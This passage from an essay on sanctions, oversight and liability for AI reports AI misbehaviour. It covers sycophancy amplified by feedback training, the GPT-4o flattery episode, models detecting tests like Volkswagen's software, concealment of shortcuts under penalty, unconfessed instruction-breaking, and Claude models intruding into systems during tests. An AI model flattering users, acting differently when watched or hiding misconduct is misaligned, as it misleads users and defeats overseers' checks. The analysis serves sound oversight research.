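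*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a wider set of faults. In the study, training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

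Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases it. In their idealised model, optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

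Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time before optimisation, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher than a correction. After optimisation, the model endorses the belief 40% of the time with β at 1 and 65% with β at 2. Optimisation amplifies whatever the raters favour, so if corrections earned the extra point instead, the rate would fall to 8% with β at 1.

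A model that rarely endorses the false belief to begin with changes much less. If it did so in 0.1% of answers, setting β to 2 would raise the rate to only 0.7%. But strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average, if a few flattering answers have extremely high scores.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also cite earlier studies in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Those studies give the prediction about capability some support, whereas Gao's experiments did not. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but developers can penalise only the biases they already know about.

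OpenAI missed this bias in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

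OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

The new model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it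 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

People corrected this fault within days, without a court or a regulator, so sanctions can work quickly. But the fault was unusually easy to notice. Millions of users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and many of them found it irritating. Nobody would have reacted the same way to a missing paragraph about anchor bolts. The ratings also failed to catch the fault, because people approved of individual answers from a model they objected to as a whole.

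### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen optimised its diesel cars for an official emissions test, much as the footbridge AI optimises for a signature. American regulators measured the exhaust of new diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and then ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, as the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015. Volkswagen had fitted the software to about 11 million cars worldwide.

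Regulators saw Volkswagen's diesel cars only in emissions tests, so they missed the pollution the cars produced on the road. That pollution harmed people's lungs whether or not anyone measured it, but it didn't make the cars harder to sell, so it gave Volkswagen no reason to stop. Correction began when engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted that its software detected tests and cut emissions during them.

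Recent language models often infer that they may be undergoing a test, and a signal that depends on observers is less useful if the model can detect when they are watching. The portable instruments worked because the car's software could not distinguish the test from an ordinary drive. Tests of language models would need to be equally hard to distinguish from normal use.

### How far better judging can help

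Training on approval often does what developers want. In both studies of reward models, moderate optimisation produced real gains before any decline. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, yet optimising for its scores made answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new ratings as the model changes should delay the decline, although it won't remove errors that the raters keep making.

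Using several raters helps if their errors differ. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 9, as in the noisier example above. Averaging nine independent raters cuts the error variance to 1 and raises the true value of the top-rated report out of 1,000 from 1.0 to 2.3. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, nine raters raise it only to about 1.3, and even an unlimited number only to about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models, or using deliberately cautious reward estimates, can also reduce overoptimisation.

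AI can also help the judges. Wen and colleagues list systems that break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate both sides of it. They add that researchers have seldom tested these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people. A second AI would help the footbridge inspector more by running the corrosion calculation than by criticising the report.

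## Whether punishment changes motives or teaches concealment

Suppose the town discovers the missing corrosion result, penalises the footbridge AI and has it retrained. The inspector finds no omissions in its next twenty reports. The AI may now disclose flaws because it expects the inspector to check, which is deterrence. It may have lost the chance to offend, perhaps because human engineers now write the corrosion chapter, which criminologists call incapacitation. It may have internalised the rule, so that it would report a flaw even if nobody checked. Or it may be leaving out as much as before and hiding the omissions better.

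The inspector's records look the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the town needs an independent count of omissions and needs to see what the AI does once it knows the checks and penalties have ended.

| What the penalty did | Omissions while the penalty is in force | Omissions once the AI knows the checks have ended |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Few | Many |
| Incapacitation | Few | Few, until the AI writes the corrosion chapter again |
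| Internalisation | Few | Few |
| Better hiding | Many, but the inspector misses them | Many |

Economists use a die-rolling game to study how people behave when they know nobody can catch them lying. Each person rolls a die in private and is paid the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. If everyone reports honestly, the average payment is about 2.5. If a large group's payments average 3.5, some of its members lied, though nobody can tell which ones. Studies of punishment seldom have such a clear measure of dishonesty.

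### Certainty, severity and prison

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found that the certainty of getting caught deters crime far more than the punishment does. Even a severe penalty deters little if offenders think they are unlikely to be caught, and they often don't know the penalty for a particular crime. A 50% chance of a $200 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, but on this evidence the $200 fine should deter more. Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, specifies that the certainty of apprehension is what matters.

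The threat of punishment can change behavior without changing motives. A thief may stop stealing while police patrol an area because he expects to be caught, then start again when they leave.

Prison is a better test of whether severe punishment changes people, because researchers can follow them after release. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 981 estimates from 116 studies that compared people sentenced to custody with people given probation or another non-custodial sentence. The average correlation between custody and reoffending was 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.096). If 46% of people given non-custodial sentences reoffend, this correlation implies that about 54% of those sent to custody do.

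Custody may not have caused that difference, because judges tend to imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend. Estimates that did not adjust for this averaged 0.098, and those that did averaged 0.067. The average was about zero in the 69 estimates from natural experiments, such as those that use the random assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges. These estimates are probably the most trustworthy, and they suggest that prison neither reforms people nor makes them worse on average. Petrich and colleagues found no conditions under which custody tended to reduce reoffending.

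The comparison is between harsher and milder sanctions, so it can't show that punishment has no effect. It also provides little evidence about concealment, because about 95% of the estimates measure new arrests, convictions or returns to prison. Someone who learned in prison how to avoid capture would count as reformed. An average effect of zero could include some people who came to respect the law, some who became more criminal and some who became more careful to avoid capture.

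### Forbidden toys

Mild penalties may do more than severe ones to change what people want. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) tested this idea on 22 children of about four at Harvard's preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

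The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror, and no child played with the forbidden toy under either threat. The children then ranked the toys again. After the mild threat, 8 of the 22 liked the forbidden toy less than before and 4 liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more. The severe threat probably didn't cause that rise, because when the experimenter took the toy away with him instead of making a threat, 7 of 11 children also came to like it more.

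Aronson and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A child who expects to lose every toy has an excellent reason to leave one alone, but a child who expects only to annoy somebody has a weaker reason, and can ease the discomfort by deciding that the toy isn't much fun. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a chapter of a BCcampus open textbook, gives another explanation, that children work out how much they like a toy partly from what they see themselves do.

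The change can replace supervision only if it lasts. Forty-five days later, 5 of the 11 children who had first received the mild threat still ranked the toy lower, compared with 2 of the 11 who had first received the severe one, a difference that could easily be chance. Jonathan Freedman ran a stronger test in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). Children who had resisted an attractive toy under a mild or severe threat got another chance to play with it several weeks later, after the threat had been removed. Those who had received only the mild threat were more likely to leave it alone. Freedman therefore measured conduct without the penalty, which distinguishes internalisation from deterrence.

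It is hard to know how far to trust these results, because the samples were small and age may matter. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 study by Allen and Allen in which preschoolers came to like a forbidden toy less, but fourth graders came to like it more. Freedman's boys were in the second to fourth grades, so the two studies are hard to reconcile, although Allen and Allen measured liking and Freedman measured play.

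*Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the largest recent test of dissonance theory, a 2024 replication in which almost 5,000 students in 19 countries wrote essays. Some wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more, because they couldn't blame the instructions. Offering students a choice made no difference, and those with and without one both moved about one point on a nine-point scale. Students who wrote on a neutral topic changed less. Critics pointed out that the students who felt freer did change more, but the replication team replied that this was an explanation after the fact.

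So acting against an attitude seems to change it, but outside pressure may not affect that change in the way the theory predicts. This weakens the explanation of the toy experiments but doesn't test their result, because nobody threatened the students.

Even if the result is sound, a child who decides that a toy is dull has not learned to respect other people's rules. A more exciting toy might still tempt the child. But a loss of interest can be useful. If a mild penalty made the footbridge AI care less about signatures, it would have less reason to deceive the inspector, even if it never cared about the town.

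### Learning to lie

*A punitive environment fosters children's dishonesty* (Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, 2011) compared children at two West African schools. According to a summary by Church for the University of Florida, staff at one school hit children with a stick, slapped them or pinched them, while staff at the other used time-outs and reprimands. An adult told each child not to look at a hidden toy, then left the room while a camera recorded the child. Among the children who peeked, 94% at the punitive school lied about it, compared with 54% at the other, and the children at the punitive school lied more convincingly.

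The camera provided an independent count of misbehavior, which punishment records lack. But Talwar and Lee did not assign children to schools at random, so the two schools may have differed in ways unrelated to discipline. The figures also cover only children who peeked, so they don't show whether fear of punishment kept others from looking.

*The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2014) describes a later experiment in which Talwar's group at McGill University varied the expected punishment. It used a similar peeking game with 372 children aged four to eight. TIME reports that 67.5% of them peeked and that 66.5% of those lied, or about 167 children. Older children were less likely to peek but more likely to lie if they did. Children told the truth more often after hearing that it would please the adult. Telling them that they would be happy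 with themselves for being truthful worked better when they did not expect punishment. This is the most direct evidence here that a threat can make children less likely to act on their own standards.

Lying and harsh punishment may also reinforce each other. Researchers at the National University of Singapore report that harsh punishment at age seven predicted more deceptive behaviour at eight, which predicted harsher punishment at nine. They found that beliefs such as "I shouldn't make mistakes" helped explain the link between punishment and dishonesty. If they are right, punishment did affect what these children cared about, but they internalised a rule against failing, and lying is one way to hide failure.

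### The price of hiding

Adults and companies can spend money on not getting caught. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that theories of law enforcement had largely ignored this, and that higher penalties give offenders a reason to spend more on it. Suppose an offender who spends x thousand dollars on hiding has a 1/(1 + x) chance of getting caught, and the fine is F thousand dollars. The expected cost of the offence is then

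x + F/(1 + x)

The offender does best by spending √F − 1. With a fine of $4,000, that means spending $1,000 and facing a 50% chance of capture, for an expected cost of $3,000. If the state raises the fine to $16,000, the offender spends $3,000, the chance of capture falls to 25%, and the expected cost rises to $7,000. The higher fine therefore deters someone who stood to gain $5,000. Someone who stood to gain $10,000 still offends, and the state catches that person half as often.

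The state could also punish hiding, but offenders would then have a reason to conceal that too. Sanchirico thinks it is usually better to gather evidence in ways that make hiding harder. For the town, this would mean testing the bolts instead of doubling the penalty for a misleading report.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also weaken a motive that was already working. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging ten shekels, then about three dollars, whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled over the following weeks, and it stayed high after these centres dropped the fine about three months later.

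Concealment can't explain this, because the teachers saw every late arrival. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and the fine led them to think of the extra time as something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have learned from the fine how the centre would treat lateness. Before it, a parent might have feared that repeated lateness would lead to a confrontation or even a lost place. When the centre charged only three dollars, parents could infer that nothing worse would happen. If so, the fine corrected a belief without changing their motives. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. A much larger fine would presumably have kept more parents on time while it lasted.

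Rewards can have similar after-effects. NYU DRI's *Our Research* describes an experiment that rewarded pupils in Indian slum schools for attending a target number of days. Average attendance rose while the reward was offered. After it ended, pupils who had attended regularly before the experiment returned to their old attendance level, but those who had attended least fell below theirs, and their test scores dropped.

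### Fair treatment

The psychologist Tom Tyler thinks people obey the law largely because they believe the authorities are entitled to obedience. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly, for example by hearing their side, tended to regard those authorities as more legitimate. They also reported breaking fewer laws, including those against speeding and shoplifting, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

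If fair treatment leads people to comply voluntarily, a sanction imposed fairly can support that compliance. A driver who gets a ticket after a respectful hearing may slow down even on an empty road. But Tyler relied on people's reports of their own conduct, and law-abiding people may already get on better with the police. Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that perceptions of fair treatment are associated with compliance, but that research had not established that changing how authorities treat people makes those people more law-abiding.

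### Separating the report from the penalty

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting mistakes. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, has received the reports since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA has agreed not to use these reports to penalise anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of a pilot's mistake in another way. But it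 normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days, did not make it deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years.

The FAA can therefore still punish recklessness, while an honest pilot gains by reporting an error. The scheme gives investigators information that pilots would otherwise have good reason to withhold, but it doesn't show that pilots become more conscientious. NASA also warns that the reports are voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how common a problem is.

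AI developers face a similar choice about whether to penalise what a model reveals. In October 2026, Google reported that accidentally penalising a model for writing about taking shortcuts had reduced how often it mentioned shortcuts more than how often it took them.

In 2025, OpenAI tried rewarding disclosure separately from task performance, as described in *How confessions can keep language models honest*. Its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then write a second text, called a confession, about whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. Another model judged the confession only for honesty, and this judgment did not affect the reward for the answer. The model could therefore admit to cheating on a task without losing any of that task's reward, and it gained a separate reward for the admission. In tests meant to provoke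 bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal misconduct, not to prevent it. The model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognise, and the judge can also make mistakes. If developers started lowering the answer's reward whenever the model confessed, the model would again have a reason to conceal misconduct. They can still use what they learn from confessions to fix a faulty test, much as the FAA can rewrite a confusing instruction without punishing the pilot who reported it.

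### When a penalty reaches the motive

A penalty can change what an agent wants only if the agent complies. Every child in Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment left the toy alone. If the mild threat had failed, the children would have had no need to explain to themselves why they hadn't played with it. The penalty should therefore be just large enough to stop the conduct, and Nagin's findings suggest that a small penalty will do that only if the agent expects to get caught.

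This is a problem because an agent that is sure it is being watched can attribute its good conduct to the watcher, just as the children could attribute theirs to the severe threat. Parents usually deal with this by supervising less as a child grows more reliable, accepting that some misconduct will go unseen. That risk is easier to accept when the misconduct involves a biscuit tin than when it involves anchor bolts.

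Honesty also has to be more rewarding than hiding. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of getting caught, hiding the corrosion earned the footbridge AI 60 points on average, while disclosing it meant losing the signature and earning nothing. If the inspector instead grants conditional approval, worth 70 points, to any bridge whose designer reports a flaw and agrees to fix it, disclosure becomes the better choice even if the inspector catches no more omissions than before. A large enough penalty for the harm itself might also get the bolts replaced, whatever the AI wants.

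With repetition, the AI might come to value disclosure for its own sake, but that depends on what else it cares about. Aronson and Carlsmith's experimenter had played with the children for several weeks before he told any of them that he would be annoyed, so his annoyance probably mattered to them. Tyler's respondents may have wanted the respect of the authorities they dealt with. Whether training gives a language model any comparable concern is a separate question. An AI that cared only about signatures would value the inspector's good opinion only for the approval it brings, and a mild penalty might teach it only that omissions are punished lightly.

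## Whether liability for outcomes ties sanctions to real harm

A court can make a company pay for a collapsed footbridge without finding out what the company or its AI wanted. If the company has to pay whenever its bridges hurt people, a polished report won't reduce what it owes after the bolts fail. The company also has a reason to look for honest mistakes, such as the estimate of two hundred people. Liability for harm is therefore the most promising way to make sanctions as hard to avoid through deception as physical consequences are. It gives the company that trains and sells the AI a reason to care what the AI leaves out, though it doesn't act directly on the AI's final values.

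### What a court has to observe

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability needs to know how much harm occurred and who caused it. Under the negligence rule, it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took.

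Under a negligence rule, courts therefore face the same problem as inspectors. A court usually learns about care from records, and an AI that writes misleading safety reports can write misleading records too. Even honest records leave out a lot, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no court can observe. A driver who pays only for proven carelessness gains little in court by checking more often, but one who pays for every accident saves money by avoiding each one.

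Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who take proper care but still hit a few pedestrians. Under negligence, drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so fares don't reflect the harm and people take too many taxis. Strict liability makes drivers pay for the accidents, which raises fares and reduces the number of rides.

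Courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under strict liability, a town sure of full compensation has less reason to limit the crowd on its bridge. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to careless victims, but then the court has to judge conduct again, this time the victim's.

### When care pays

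Suppose a collapse would do $100 million of harm, and the company that supplies the footbridge AI can spend $1 million on independent corrosion checks. The checks cut the chance of a collapse from 3% to 1%. If the company always pays for the full harm, it expects to lose $3 million without the checks and $2 million with them ($1 million for the checks and $1 million in damages). It therefore buys the checks, even if it cares only about money.

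The result changes if the company sometimes escapes payment:

| Situation | Expected cost without checks | Expected cost with checks | Do the checks pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company always pays in full | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Investigators trace one collapse in four to the company | $0.75 million | $1.25 million | No |
| They trace one in four, and the court multiplies damages by four | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |
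| They trace every collapse, but the company has only $20 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Company spends $0.3 million on concealment, which cuts tracing from certain to one in four | $1.05 million | $1.55 million | No |

In the fourth row, the money for the checks is separate from the $20 million. In the last row, the company's cheapest option is to hide its role and skip the checks, which costs it $1.05 million, compared with $2 million for being careful and open.

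Shavell's general rule is that if a court catches those responsible with probability q, it should multiply damages by 1/q. He would apply the multiplier to a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one that causes harm in plain sight. If the court multiplied damages by four for everyone, a careful company that was open about its role would expect to lose $5 million, while one that hid its role would expect to lose only $2.3 million. The multiplier would make the bridge safer but encourage concealment. To avoid this, the court has to determine which companies hid something, which again means judging conduct.

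A multiplier also can't help if the company can't pay the extra damages. A company with $20 million loses the same amount whether the court awards $100 million or $400 million. Strict liability can work less well than negligence in such cases. Without the checks, a company with $40 million would expect to lose $1.2 million. Under strict liability, it would skip the checks because buying them would raise its expected cost to $1.4 million, made up of $1 million for the checks and $400,000 in expected damages. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, it would buy the checks because they would free it from all damages and cost only $1 million.

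Compulsory insurance can solve this problem. An insurer that knows whether the company checks for corrosion could charge about $1 million for full cover if the company does and $3 million if it doesn't. The checks would then pay for themselves, and the company would need only enough money for the premium. But if the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same price either way, and the insured company loses its remaining financial reason to be careful. The insurer therefore needs its own way to examine the bridge, because otherwise the AI can mislead the insurer as it misled the inspector.

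### Injuries that lead to no claim

Even well-designed damages have no effect if nobody claims them. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) measured how often patients injured by medical negligence make no claim. The study matched the medical records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 with statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers read the records to identify patients injured by negligent treatment.

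From the sample, Localio and colleagues estimated that negligence had injured 27,179 patients across the state, while patients filed 3,570 claims. That ratio of 7.6 injuries per claim makes the system look more accurate than it was, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. Only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. To make up for the injuries that led to no claim, courts would have had to multiply damages by about 65, even if every justified claim had succeeded. This would also have punished some doctors whom patients sued without good reason.

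This system was based on negligence, and the reviewers could have misjudged some cases. Strict liability might lead to more claims, because patients would no longer have to prove that a doctor was careless. But they would still have to realise that the treatment had hurt them, rather than the illness, and a patient who was already very sick may never suspect it.

### Tracing and valuing harm

Sometimes a company has clearly done harm, but it's impossible to tell which people it harmed. Suppose 100 people in a town would get a certain cancer anyway, and a factory's pollution raises the number to 120. The chance that the factory caused any particular case is 20 in 120, or about 17%. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the chance is above 50%, so the factory pays nothing. If the factory caused 150 extra cases instead, the chance would be 60% and it would pay for all 250.

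Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. If a factory's pollution raised the number of cancer cases from 100 to 120, the factory would pay a sixth of the damages in each case, which equals the full damages for 20 cases. This gives the factory the right incentive, but only if the court knows how many cases there would have been without the pollution. Courts would face the same difficulty with an AI that slightly raises the rate of some common problem.

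Courts also have to put a price on harm, which is hard when the thing lost has no market price, such as a family photo album. Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so the payment for a child's death is low because any earnings would have come many years later. If a court counted only $40 million of the harm from the footbridge, the company would again save money by skipping the corrosion checks. Shavell suggests adding fines, which could bring the company's total payment closer to the real harm without changing what victims receive.

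### Texas oil wells

Oil and gas drilling is good evidence of what happens when companies can't avoid paying. A small driller whose well pollutes the groundwater can go bankrupt and leave the damage to others. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to obtain a bond or similar cover, under which a third party pays if the driller doesn't. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), insurers based their prices on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

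Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) compared drillers before and after the change. The state phased in the rule from March 2002 as each firm renewed its annual licence, and firms could not choose their renewal month. The number of wells abandoned per lease (a right to drill on a piece of land) by firms leaving the industry fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

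Something else might have made drilling safer in those years, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. In that comparison, blowouts in Texas fell by 51%, though this estimate is less precise. He also found that the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

Much of the improvement came from changes in which firms were drilling. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The small firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production. The rule did this without having to make anyone care about groundwater, because it made drilling unprofitable for some firms that had relied on never having to pay.

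Companies can also avoid a liability by selling the asset that carries it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a later study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, which followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Owners must eventually seal each well, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later than those that hadn't, and wells that went to small firms were especially likely to stay open. Some of these sales are probably innocent, since small firms can run a declining well more cheaply. But an AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest products to a small company with little to lose.

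An AI agent is an extreme case of this problem because it usually owns nothing to pay damages with. Shavell recommends holding a party liable for harm caused by someone it controls, as employers are for their employees. For AI, the liable party would be the developer or the company that uses the system. This works only if that party has enough money to pay for the harm and can change how the AI behaves.

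### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main way of governing advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law already applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which can seriously hurt other people even when those responsible are careful. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, his plan would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities, and courts would award punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

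Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Ordinary liability won't deter a developer from risking the deaths of most of humanity, because the lawsuit would come only afterwards. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that suggests a catastrophe could have happened, so that the developer pays for part of that risk earlier.

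Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100,000 for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe. Ordinary damages for the accident would give the developer a reason to spend only up to $100,000 on preventing both. If the court added $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened, the developer's expected payment would rise by $100 million, which matches the expected cost of the catastrophe.

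This restores the right incentive only if reducing the chance of the accident also reduces the chance of the catastrophe. The developer might find a cheap fix that cuts the accident risk to 0.1% but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. Expected liability would then fall from about $100 million to $10 million, and society would be less likely to get the warning that an accident provides. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this is a "potential Goodhart problem". He proposes that courts give heavy weight to how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers pay most for accidents they can prevent only by making the model safer.

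That is a sensible answer, but it requires a court to judge how two risks are connected when one of them has never materialized. The court must also estimate the chance and cost of the catastrophe. Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance alone, which in the example would change the punitive damages from $10 billion to $100 million. Strict liability was attractive because courts had to observe only actual harm, and Weil's punitive damages give up much of that advantage.

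Very large penalties for small accidents also give developers more reason to hide them. When a near miss hurts nobody, usually nobody can sue for damages, even if it reveals more about the risk than a harmful accident would. A separate rule would have to require developers to report near misses.

Another objection is that regulators could prevent a catastrophe instead of making developers pay for smaller accidents of the same kind. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. Liability also gives developers a reason to find out which precautions work, whereas a regulator has to know already. But a developer can learn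 from a lawsuit only if courts still function after the accident, which for some risks is a strong reason to have both liability and regulation.

### The law at the end of 2026

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable, even if it was not at fault, when the agent harms people, but not when it only loses them money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

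A claimant must still show that the product was defective, so the rule is less strict than it sounds. The directive makes defects easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new proposal, about the gaps this left. It is unclear who should pay when an AI does harm during testing, before anyone has sold it, as when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that by late October European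 lawmakers were split over whether to bring liability rules back. One Green member argued that harmful AI should no more be called innovative than a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish enough information about how the models work.

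### Crashes and diffuse harm

Liability works best for harm that people can count, such as car crashes. A crash has a time, a place and usually a victim who knows about it, and the car's sensors record what happened. In 2024, researchers from the driverless car company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo took part in the study, but an insurer has good reason to want accurate figures, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

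Many other harms from AI leave no such record. If a shopping assistant steers ten million people towards products that cost $5 more than they should, they lose $50 million in total, but hardly anyone will notice or sue over $5. Shavell compares such harms to those from odourless, invisible chemicals that cause cancer. He thinks the state is often better placed to act than victims who don't know that something is hurting them.

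Eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. The states want damages, civil penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving AI unless its developers can show that it is aligned with human values.

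If the allegations are true, the harm is real, but it is much harder to count than crashes. Someone who becomes isolated while talking to a chatbot may enjoy the conversations and see no injury. If that person's health gets worse, a court has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. The states can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under consumer protection laws and accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. But the cases then depend heavily on what OpenAI knew and said, and less on the harm itself.

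OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog Common Sense Media reported in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended. In a similar case, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media. The settlement also required stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, but by then many of the teenagers who had first used those platforms were adults.

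## Whether language models hold values as firmly as knowledge

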